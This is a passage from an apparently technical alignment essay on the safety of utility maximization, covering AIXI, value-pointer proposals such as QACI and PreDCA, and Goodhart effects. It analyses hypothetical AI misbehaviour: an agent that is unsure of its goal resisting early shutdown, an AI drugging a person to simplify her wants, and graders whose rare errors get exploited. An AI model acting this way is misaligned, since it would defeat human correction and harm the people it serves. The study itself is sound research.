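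The same assumption causes trouble even without simulators. Suppose the bridge-building machine runs AIXI with the right utility function and needs copper. A nearby cabinet contains plenty, but it also houses the machine's processor. AIXI's programs take its actions as inputs, and none of them models how those actions are produced. By default, the machine therefore expects to go on choosing well after it strips the copper from the cabinet. It might learn otherwise by watching similar machines break down, but nothing in its prior leads it to think that it resembles them.

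A perfect utility function doesn't help here. It correctly gives 0 to a future with a dead machine and no bridge, but the machine fails to predict that future. The machine also may not guard the chip that stores its function, because it doesn't predict that a change to the function would alter its later actions. Dewey's agent does predict this, so it protects its function, but AIXI assumes that its way of choosing stays fixed.

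A related question comes up in work on AIXI with general utility functions. Some of AIXI's programs stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter consider reading the missing probability either as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of their examples, a cautious action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the output stops before the reward arrives. A reward in the first cycle counts for a half, in the second for a quarter, and so on.

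| Policy | Value if the missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

On the second reading, the agent assumes the worst continuation it considers possible. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 every cycle, so the risky policy looks better. If 0 is also a possible reward, the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3. The rewards for each action are the same throughout, and whether the agent risks its existence depends on how its designers interpret a gap in its beliefs.

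The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this joint AIXI. They test its beliefs on an environment that returns each action as the reward, so that a 1 earns 1 and a 0 earns 0. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule. However, an adversary has to choose the sequence, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI does learn in every environment without randomness.

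Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about other machines of the same kind. Reflective AIXI is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses can include the true description of its world, including itself. It still requires unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program.

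*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to build agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. The agent also treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays one round of a game against an exact copy. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An ordinary agent that thinks its copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. The embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

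Both agents want only their own points, but they act differently because they have different beliefs about themselves. Better beliefs about themselves don't guarantee safety either. For example, people who had asked one copy to report the other's mistakes might prefer that the two not cooperate.

### Safe pairs

The existence claim therefore needs a correction when the function scores outcomes. Let $M(u,P)$ be the set of plans with the highest expected score under function $u$ and beliefs $P$. The pair is safe if

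$$\varnothing\neq M(u,P)\subseteq A$$

Proving that a safe pair of utility function and beliefs exists is as easy as proving that a safe utility function exists, because a function that rewards the agent only for following one acceptable plan is safe with almost any beliefs.

A more useful claim is that some utility function is safe to maximize given true beliefs, meaning beliefs that match the actual probabilities of each plan's outcomes. The dam machine's function is safe in this sense in its small world. A function based on the verdicts of ideally reflective judges who saw only real outcomes would also be safe in this sense, if their judgement were good enough.

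Someone might hope to keep the wrong beliefs and choose a function that makes up for them. For an agent with a fixed lifetime that stands outside its world, this is always possible in principle. Let $P^*$ be the true probabilities, and suppose the agent's own beliefs $P$ give at least some probability to everything that could really happen. Replace $u$ with

$$u'(h)=u(h)\,\frac{P^*(h)}{P(h)}$$

where $P(h)$ and $P^*(h)$ are the probabilities of the observations in $h$, given the actions in it. When the agent multiplies by $P(h)$, its mistaken probabilities cancel, and it ranks the plans as true beliefs would. The dam machine overestimates the chance of a burst 20,000 times, so the new function counts the 10,000 deaths as half a death. The machine then expects 0.01 deaths from keeping the gates shut, which is the right figure, and leaves the valley alone.

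But people could write such a function only if they already knew the true probabilities, in which case they could give the machine those probabilities instead. The new function would also be dangerous in any machine with accurate beliefs, because that machine would count the destruction of a town as half a death.

AIXI also can't be relied on to reach true beliefs by itself. Leike and Hutter note that its estimate of what its own policy will earn becomes accurate as it follows that policy, but this doesn't extend to actions it never takes. The agent with the two buttons is exactly right about the left one, but it stays wrong about the right one because it never presses it. Exhaustive maximization depends on beliefs about untried actions, because it compares every possible plan and the agent carries out only one.

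## Writing the function down or pointing to it

An agent with true beliefs still needs a function to maximize. People can supply a direct description, which lists what they value item by item, or a pointer, which is a short instruction that picks out their values through something else, such as human brains, human behaviour or a procedure for working the values out. For example, a town that wants a bridge could write 300 pages about strength, cost, noise and appearance, or it could write "the bridge our council would choose after a year's study" and leave the machine to work out which bridge that is. Coherent extrapolated volition is also a pointer, although Yudkowsky described it only in words.

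A pointer can specify a utility function exactly even if nobody can fully compute the function. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this kind of definition to "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is easy to define and very hard to compute.

### How short a pointer could be

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs human values without any input has to contain all the information in them, but a program that points to them can leave most of that information in people's heads and in what they do and write. It only has to turn a complete physical description of the universe into the values of the people in it, and a superintelligent AI could probably work out the physical facts. Such a program could plausibly be much shorter than any direct description. But as of 2017,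 critics had quickly refuted every formal proposal for one.

A correct pointer would solve most of the alignment problem. People could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked, and much of the caution they wanted would follow from the AI knowing facts such as that the world is fragile and that the AI will understand its goal better in a month.

A wrong pointer is much less useful, even if the AI starts out unsure of its goal. Suppose it gives equal probability to three utility functions and believes that people know which is right. It expects a score of 40 if it acts on its present guess, 70 if it lets people decide, and 95 if it watches people until it knows which function is right and then acts. It therefore prefers to watch and then act, and it may resist an early shutdown that would prevent this. If the right function was never among the three, the AI settles on a wrong one and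 defends it as firmly as if its designers had given it that function from the start. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

### One choice, three explanations

Human behaviour seems a natural thing to point to, because an AI can observe so much of it. But people make mistakes, so the AI has to infer both what they want and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

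$$p(R)=\pi$$

where $R$ is a reward function that represents what the person wants, $\pi$ is the policy the person follows, and $p$ is a "planner", which contains all of the person's skill, biases and stupidity. The AI sees $\pi$ and has to work out $p$ and $R$.

Suppose Nora takes the stairs at work instead of the lift. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for stairs | Reward for lift | How she chooses |
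|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to take the stairs and is rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| She wants to avoid the stairs and is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| She has a fixed habit and wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs whatever the rewards |

An AI that wanted to help her would keep the stairs clear if the first explanation were right and brick them up if the second were. If the third were right, nothing it did would matter to her. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations fit every choice she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the AI knew what she would do in every possible situation, every reward function could still be paired with some planner that produces her behavior.

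An AI could favour the simplest explanation, as AIXI does. This preference is known as Occam's razor, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't solve the problem here. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit Nora can easily compute her policy from them, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each of the three explanations adds only a few lines to a description of the policy. The habit explanation, for instance, consists of the policy plus an instruction to ignore rewards. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length. (The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. A contrived one could make any explanation short, as with AIXI's prior.)

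Suppose a full description of Nora's behaviour takes a million bits, the habit explanation takes 100 more, and an accurate account of her wants and biases takes 1,000 more. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the habit explanation is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as likely as the accurate one.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the accurate account is longer. They argue that it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to define what counts as rational, and people disagree about this between and within cultures, and sometimes change their own minds within minutes. These are good reasons, but the conjecture could be false. Perhaps the shortest way to predict Nora is to describe what she wants and where she goes wrong, since her brain may work something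 like that. The accurate account would then be about as short as the others.

Even then, the AI could not use simplicity to tell her wants from their exact opposite. If $(p,R)$ fits, so does a version that reverses the sign of every reward and makes the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, and reversing both takes very little code. Suppose only these two explanations remain. If the reversed one is one bit longer, the AI gives Nora's real wants a probability of 2/3 and serves them. If the designers happen to use a programming language in which the reversed one is one bit shorter, the AI works against her in everything it does.

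The AI can't play safe either, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose one button is worth 1 point and another is worth 0, and the AI doesn't know which is which. It loses half a point on average if it tosses a coin, and may lose a whole point if it simply picks one.

The AI may also have a reason to change the behaviour it is learning from. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that can override a person's behaviour, for example with drugs. Suppose leaving Nora alone scores 10. The AI could instead drug her until all she does is press a button, which is an easy desire to satisfy. Drugging her scores 2,000 if her drugged behaviour expresses her real wants and 0 if it doesn't, and the AI puts the chance that it does at 1%. The expected score from drugging her is 20, so the AI drugs her even though it thinks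 this is almost certainly wrong.

People still manage to understand each other fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Designers would have to give the AI some of these. It might also help to examine the algorithm a person uses to make decisions. In another of their examples, Alice may call a bet at poker because she wants Bob's money and thinks from the cards that she will win, or because she wants to flatter Bob and thinks from his manner that he will win. Someone who examined her algorithm could tell whether she was estimating the cards or reading Bob, but only if they already knew what its parts represented.

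### Wanting things that may not exist

Even if an AI could separate Nora's wants from her mistakes, it would still need to know what her wants are about. She wants her friends to be happy, not just to smile convincingly. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) observes that most of what people care about consists of latent variables, which are things in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. Nora infers trees, friends and moods from the light that reaches her eyes. Her values depend on those inferred things, some of which may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy if there are no ghosts.

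An AI could avoid the question by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. They would rank a world low if its pictures showed mass graves, but they might miss a massacre that the pictures left out. The AI could then learn that people prefer unreported massacres to reported ones. People could instead rank the AI's actions, but they can't predict what most of those actions would do. Some actions might not even fit their model of the world, as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

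Behaviour leaves gaps here even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose Nora's utility is

$$u=h_{\text{near}}+w\,h_{\text{far}}$$

where $h_{\text{near}}$ is the happiness of people her choices affect, $h_{\text{far}}$ is the happiness of people they don't, and $w$ is how much she cares about the second group. She makes the same choices whether $w$ is 0, 1 or 100. A powerful AI might affect both groups, so it needs to know $w$, and nothing she does will reveal it.

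The AI also has to decide whose model to use. Nora's model contains the things she values but may predict badly. The AI's own model may predict very well, yet contain nothing that matches what she means by a friend or a ghost. Wentworth thinks many human concepts do have a match. Trees, for example, form a pattern that even an alien would find useful, because studying one tree teaches something about others. But there is no general method for finding the match, and no agreed account of what makes something a match. (Language models may already have good matches for many human concepts, which is one source of optimism about alignment.)

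Abram Demski, whose posts suggested the name of the problem, replied that nobody should expect to solve it with one general rule imposed from outside. People are used to finding out that something they valued isn't real. An AI could learn how they would want to handle such discoveries, which may differ from how they actually handle them. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might start to care about keeping the memory of the dead alive, and would not want an AI to decide for them that their concern had been meaningless.

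Demski also thinks an AI should learn people's prior beliefs along with their values, meaning the priors they would endorse on reflection rather than the ones their brains happen to use. Even an AI that has Nora's utility function exactly right may make plans she distrusts if it believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't trust that belief. This seems right, but it means that a pointer has to pick out her prior as well as her utility function.

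### Simulating a person or reading a brain

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for defining an AI's goal by a procedure that would work out the right one. Christiano's proposal needs a mathematical model of one human brain and a description of an imaginary environment in which that person has powerful resources and can think for centuries. The AI's utility function is whatever the person finally decides on.

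Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but it is definite enough for people to raise specific objections to it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that somebody has to choose whom to simulate, from what point in their life, in what surroundings and for how long. Even the model of the brain involves moral choices. Hunger makes people less generous, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation, but someone who could not feel hunger might lose some of their sympathy for people who do. The essay objects that this turns the question of right and wrong into "how long do we run the simulation?"

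This describes the choices fairly, but different simulations could all produce safe functions. A more serious problem is that nobody can run a simulation to find out, and even an idealized judge might go wrong in the ways Turner and Baker describe.

The AI might also influence the process that defines its goal. In one version of the idea, the simulated process returns a single number, and the AI tries to make it as large as possible. If the people in the simulation choose the number by predicting what the AI will do, the AI's choices affect theirs, and it may find a choice that makes them return a large number for a bad reason. The designers can keep all information about the AI out of the simulation at the start, but the simulated people may later decide to study the AI because they are supposed to be defining its goal.

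June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI tries to read values out of brains without relying on one person's long reflection. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. The program works roughly as follows.

1. For each brain, it looks for a decision algorithm, a set of beliefs, preferences and rules whose steps match the brain's physical steps. Translating a brain state into a belief and then reasoning from it must give the same result as letting the brain run and translating afterwards.
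2. Among the algorithms that match, it prefers those that compress the brain's behaviour well and make the person coherent and rational.
3. It works out what the person's thoughts refer to, starting from sensations and building up to ideas such as "the cause of this sensation".
4. It simulates every way the person could develop. Futures count for more if they are likely, if they satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and if the person has not become someone else along the way.
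5. It combines everyone's resulting utility functions into one, using a rule that finds something like their centre of gravity.

The preference for rational explanations in step 2 is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann thought necessary. It counts against the view that Nora is perfectly anti-rational. Ku's program also examines the brain's workings, so it has evidence beyond her behaviour.

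Ku's first version of the combined function could only rank outcomes. In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a commenter asked how it would choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. A ranking of arch, footbridge and no bridge doesn't determine that choice. Ku agreed and said the function would have to rank gambles as well. The commenter also noted that the compromise between people changes with how the designers divide the world into outcomes. Ku replied that the initial version takes that division as given, which leaves a large part of the pointers problem unsolved.

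Another objection concerns what a brain's contents refer to. In the comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a reader imagines a thermostat in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. Nobody can tell the thermostat's goal from the spring alone, because the switch might control a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answers that human thoughts refer to the outside world because people reason about the causes of what they sense, which a thermostat doesn't do. The reader's deeper point is that a perfect predictor could forecast a brain from physics alone, without needing to attribute any wants to it. If so, the best description of a person in terms of wants depends on the standards of whoever is describing them, and the AI should use human standards.

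A commenter on the talk preferred Christiano's design because it depends less on a theory of what moral claims mean. Ku objects that it simulates a whole person, including their biases, and that centuries in a strange environment might leave that person stuck in old prejudices, slightly insane or no longer the same person. Ku would rather isolate the part of a person's thinking that reasons correctly about what to value and extend only that. Ku's approach would remove some errors, but it requires a correct theory of which changes of mind are reasoning and which are distortion, while Christiano's design leaves that judgment to the simulated person.

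Ku wrote the proposal as computer code, which makes gaps easier to find. At the time of the 2019 discussion, about 42% of its procedures had an automated test. These were mostly the simpler ones, because present-day computers can't run code meant for an infinitely powerful machine. The talk is from 2021, and Ku's forum posts include no later version of the proposal.

### Finding a file or finding the user

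A computer file is easier to pick out of a physical description of the universe than a brain is, because a file is an exact string of bits. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) uses this fact. Someone puts a question file on a computer, and after an interval a person saves an answer file. The AI then considers what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good scoring of actions. The person's answer can also set up another interval with a new question, so short periods of work can add up to a long chain of reflection.

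Leake and Persson (2023) give the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. They start with all computable universes and weight the simpler ones more heavily. To help the AI find its own universe, they supply two huge files of observations, which might include Wikipedia, the AI's code and a copy of a language model. The formula then involves a search for pairs of short, fast programs. One program separates the question file from the rest of the world's state, and the other rebuilds the world with a different question in it. A further search finds the answer file in the future of that altered world. The AI reads the answer as a mathematical function that scores every available action.

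*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* grants that in worlds other than the original, such programs would return "garbage" the immense majority of the time. The correct answer is meant to stand out because the garbage is different each time. Suppose the correct answer gets a millionth of the total weight and the rest is spread evenly over a trillion wrong texts. Each wrong text then gets about a trillionth, so the correct answer outweighs each of them by a factor of about a million. But if a thousandth of the weight falls on one wrong text, such as a blank page, that text outweighs the correct answer by a factor of 1,000.

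Leake and Persson therefore require every answer to carry a signature, a long code that stray text would almost never contain. The AI must be unable to compute the code, however clever it is, while people outside the AI can. They suggest that this might require a quantum computer, and they do not specify the exact function. Their formula also gives more weight to matches close in time to the real question, because somebody elsewhere might copy the question file to make the search find their copy instead. This concern is similar to the one about simulators and AIXI's prior.

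Leake and Persson are also unsure how the formula should combine scores when different hypotheses about the world lead to different ones. It could average them or use a bargaining rule that gives less influence to threats. They chose to score actions instead of worlds because they saw no benefit in a function over worlds. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, is less certain that a function over actions can replace one over worlds, because maximizing the expected utility of the world might be a useful principle for organizing a system.

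No computer could calculate the QACI formula exactly, so the AI would have to make good guesses about its result. The designers would have to give the AI this goal before it could make such guesses, because a system that capable might already be dangerous. Leake and Persson thought their 2023 version had most of the critical details, but the undecided ones include the signature, which the search for the answer depends on.

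Leake proposed QACI as an alternative to Vanessa Kosoy's method, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). PreDCA does not require a chosen brain or a file. The AI is supposed to use a general theory of agents to work out who its user is, what the user wants, and how to help. Leake found it hard to predict whether Kosoy's mathematics would capture the right part of a user's mind.

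In Kosoy's theory, an AI has beliefs about the physical world and about the results of computer programs. It can test whether the world contains a particular program by asking whether the world would look different if the program gave a different result. Once it has found the programs, it measures how well each one serves a given utility function $U$:

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[U(\pi)\ge U(\pi_G)\big]$$

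Here $\pi_G$ is the policy that program $G$ follows, and $\pi$ is a random policy drawn from some distribution $\xi$. If only one random policy in a thousand does at least as well as $G$, then $g$ is about 10. The AI subtracts the length of $U$ in bits from $g$, because otherwise even a rock would score highly on a function written to reward exactly what the rock does. The program is probably pursuing the function with the highest result.

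Nora's case shows what this measure does well and where it can fail. Suppose she makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices in her life, a full description of her policy takes 300 bits, and all $2^{1000}$ possible policies are equally likely under $\xi$.

| What Nora might be pursuing | Length in bits | Chance that a random policy does as well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real wants | 100 | $2^{-600}$ | 500 |
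| The opposite of her real wants | 101 | Nearly 1 | About −101 |
| Acting exactly as she does act | 300 | $2^{-1000}$ | 700 |

The opposite of her wants scores very badly, because nearly any policy would serve it better than hers does. By assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want, the measure removes the ambiguity of sign, which simplicity alone could not do. But the highest total goes to a function that only rewards Nora for doing what she does. An AI that adopted it would learn nothing about what she would like to change. A distribution that favours policies with short descriptions might prevent this. Her own policy would then have a probability of about $2^{-300}$, which brings the last row down to 0, while her real wants could still score up to 200. The result therefore depends heavily on $\xi$.

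To find its user, the AI looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented its existence by acting differently. Nora qualifies if she wrote its code, but so might the electrician who wired her laboratory. A later step must choose among these candidates and exclude distant beings trying to pose as the user. The AI then serves what the user wanted just before the AI came into existence. It gains nothing by drugging Nora, since nothing that happens to her later can change the function. This is a good answer to the case in which an AI overrides someone's behaviour, but it also means that Nora's later changes of mind do not alter the AI's goal.

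*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) aims to explain the proposal in less mathematical terms. Kosoy later developed it under the name physicalist superimitation. She thinks the strongest objection to the underlying theory is its monotonicity principle, under which an agent can't prefer that a computation not happen. But people do have such preferences, since they would rather a mind in agony did not exist. Every solution she knows of requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

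### Exact definitions with unknown results

All four proposals are still theoretical in 2026. They show that people can write down a candidate, or most of one, without knowing whether it is safe. A much simpler function also shows this. If the $10^{10^{100}}$th digit of π is even, the function gives 1 to building the town's bridge and 0 to everything else. If the digit is odd, it gives 1 to flooding the town and 0 to everything else. The definition is complete, but nobody knows whether the function is safe or disastrous.

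The four proposals are much better than this, since each comes with reasons to expect a good result. But people can check those reasons only one part at a time. Christiano's proposal requires the right model of a brain, a harmless environment and a person who thinks well for centuries. QACI requires finding the right universe, the right file and the right answer, and the person has to answer wisely. If a proposal has five such parts and each has an independent 90% chance of working, there is only about a 59% chance that all five work.

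Engineers would normally raise that figure by running the whole system and checking the output. Here they could run only small versions, such as a simple artificial agent whose wants they had chosen. A proposal that identified those wants incorrectly would clearly be wrong, but one that identified them correctly might still fail on a human brain, for which nobody has a list of the right answers.

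## How much error exhaustive search forgives

Any utility function that people write down or point to will probably score some plans wrongly, but some errors do no harm. In the bridge example, the stone arch is worth 90 and the film of a flawless bridge is worth 0. A function whose scores were all off by up to 44 points would still rank the arch above the film. It might rank the footbridge above the arch, but people would accept a footbridge.

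Suppose the best acceptable plan is worth at least Δ more than every unacceptable one. If every score is off by less than Δ/2, the top-scoring plan is acceptable, because the best acceptable plan outscores every unacceptable one even if it is underrated and they are overrated. The camera function is unsafe because it overrates the film by 100.

This guarantee depends on the largest error for any plan. Tests usually measure the typical error, which can be tiny even if one plan in a trillion is wildly overrated.

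### The optimizer's curse

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse, the bias towards choosing overrated options. Suppose a town compares three projects that are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the town should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 if it picks that project. With ten such projects the expected disappointment is 1.54, and with a million it is 4.86.

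The curse does not require the projects to be equally good. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ an estimate that is right on average. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$E[\hat v_w]\ \ge\ E[\hat v_b]\ =\ v_b\ \ge\ E[v_w]$$

The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for $b$, which on average equals the true value of $b$. Since no option is worth more than $b$, the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as the winner's true value. The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better, because errors then rarely change the winner. In a correction to the original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some wrong simulation figures but confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart.

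Their remedy was Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the town decides how good such projects usually are and how much they vary, then pulls each estimate towards the usual value. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$, errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, and both are normal and independent, the adjusted estimate is

$$m+(\hat v-m)\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

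With equal variances and a mean of 0, an estimate of 6 is adjusted to 3. If the assumptions are right, the adjusted estimate of the winner is correct on average, so the expected disappointment is zero. According to the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the blogger also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis in an article co-written a year after Smith and Winkler's.

The remedy does more to correct the town's expectations than to improve its choice. If every estimate shrinks by the same proportion, the same project still ranks first. The adjustment can change which project ranks first only if the town knows that some estimates are less reliable than others.

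Turner and Baker accept that the remedy works when the prior and the error variances are right. But they argue that a search over a vast plan space would find and exploit any large flaw in either. Suppose a machine scores a million plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. It halves every score because it assumes that the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. That is correct for most plans, but the errors for a thousand strange ones have a standard deviation of 10. The best ordinary plan scores about 6.9 and the best strange plan about 33. After halving, the strange plan still wins with about 16, but its true value averages only 0.3. A machine using the correct error variances would have chosen the ordinary plan, whose true value averages about 3.4.

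### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

Exhaustive search can work well despite errors, as it does with the ordinary plans in that example. If true values and errors are independent and both standard normal, the best-scoring of a million plans has an average score of 6.88 and an average true value of 3.44. The best plan available is worth about 4.86 on average, so the machine gets roughly 71% of the value it would get with perfect scores. If people accept any plan worth more than 1, the chosen plan has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unacceptable.

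Half of the winner's score is true value because two fairly lucky draws are much more likely than one extremely lucky draw. A true value of 3.44 with an error of 3.44 is over 100,000 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6.88.

With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is more likely to come from one extreme error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Financial returns are an example. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds $x$ in size is $1/x^3$ for $x$ of 1 or more, and errors are as often too low as too high. In a million plans, the largest upward error is typically about 90. No plan has a true value close to that, so the highest-scoring plan is almost always the one with the largest upward error, and its true value is close to the average of 0.

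| Plans searched | Winner's average true value with normal errors | Winner's average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| One billion | 4.3 | 0.005 |
| One trillion | 5.0 | 0.0005 |

More search improves the result in the middle column and worsens it in the last. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a machine that picks at random among plans scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

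Anyone who argues that a nearly right utility function is safe to maximize exhaustively therefore needs its errors to be small on average, have light tails, and be unrelated to the plan's true value. Those who think it unsafe can grant that the function is accurate for almost every plan, but they have to explain why the rare errors would be so large. Evidence about typical plans can't settle the disagreement.

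Light tails alone are not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a function with normal errors for plans whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and no errors for the rest. These errors average zero for every true value, but their standard deviation is 2, twice that of the true values. The very highest scores therefore come from overrated mediocre plans, and the winner's expected true value never climbs far. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because among the mediocre plans the better ones need slightly less luck.)

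Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but many plans, good and bad, may then tie at the cap. A cap can also hide real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### One error in a billion

Graders can also fail in an all-or-nothing way, like the reflective judges who gave full marks to one bad plan in 10³⁰. For a smaller example, suppose a machine chooses one of 10 actions at each of 12 steps, so it has $10^{12}$ possible plans. If the grader mistakenly gives full marks to one plan in a billion, about 1,000 bad plans get full marks. With 13 steps, about 10,000 would. For each extra step, the grader's error rate must fall tenfold to keep that number constant.

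To expect fewer than one such plan in the 12-step problem, people need an error rate below one in a trillion. Random testing can't practically establish that, because 95% confidence would require checking about three trillion plans without finding an error, which is more plans than the machine has. People would instead need an argument about how the grader works.

### Proxies that leave something out

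These calculations treat errors as random, but some errors are systematic. A proxy may ignore something people care about, as when a school measures test scores but not curiosity. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of this case (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021), people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, every attribute has a lowest possible level, and the robot's proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

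One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. None can fall below 0, and because users' attention is limited, their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designer tells the system to maximize only revenue plus engagement quality. The starting levels below are invented.

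| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. But the system keeps increasing them past the best balance, until diversity and well-being are gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the system settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the system could trade a little of it for more of something the proxy counts.

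This alone doesn't prove that the final state is bad. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is arbitrarily bad:

- For any level of utility, the states that meet the resource limit and reach that level form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one missing attribute can fall low enough.

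The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with true utility $x+y$ and the resource limit $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy drives beauty to 0 and happiness to about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it does not distinguish the loss from the gain. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7, a loss from either starting point.

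The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth replaces $x+y$ with an S-shaped function of $x+y$ that stays between 0 and 1. The condition now fails, but the states are still ranked in the same order, so maximizing happiness alone goes wrong in the same way.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest true utility has more than the minimum of some attribute that the proxy omits. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The world with 3 of each attribute meets this condition, but the one with 2 of each does not.

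Neth's conditions seem better suited to questions of safety because people can ask whether each condition holds in a particular case. Actual Balance makes the proxy unsafe if people accept only plans that leave the world at least as good as it is now, but the proxy may still be safe if they would tolerate some loss.

None of this rules out a safe function. The true utility function omits nothing, so the theorems don't apply to it. They also assume that the proxy always rewards more of what it counts, so they don't cover a function that gives one harmless plan a score of 1 and every other plan 0. The theorems matter for whether people could find a useful safe function, because people are likely to leave out whatever they can't measure.

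Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the robot could keep the omitted attributes constant, or that people could keep updating the proxy. Neth replies that both remedies may require measuring the things people used a proxy to avoid measuring.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent maximizes it. They consider functions that score only outcomes, and they derive a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe one needs:

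$$I\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;D\!\left(V_{\text{safe}}\,\middle\|\,V_{\text{blind}}\right)$$

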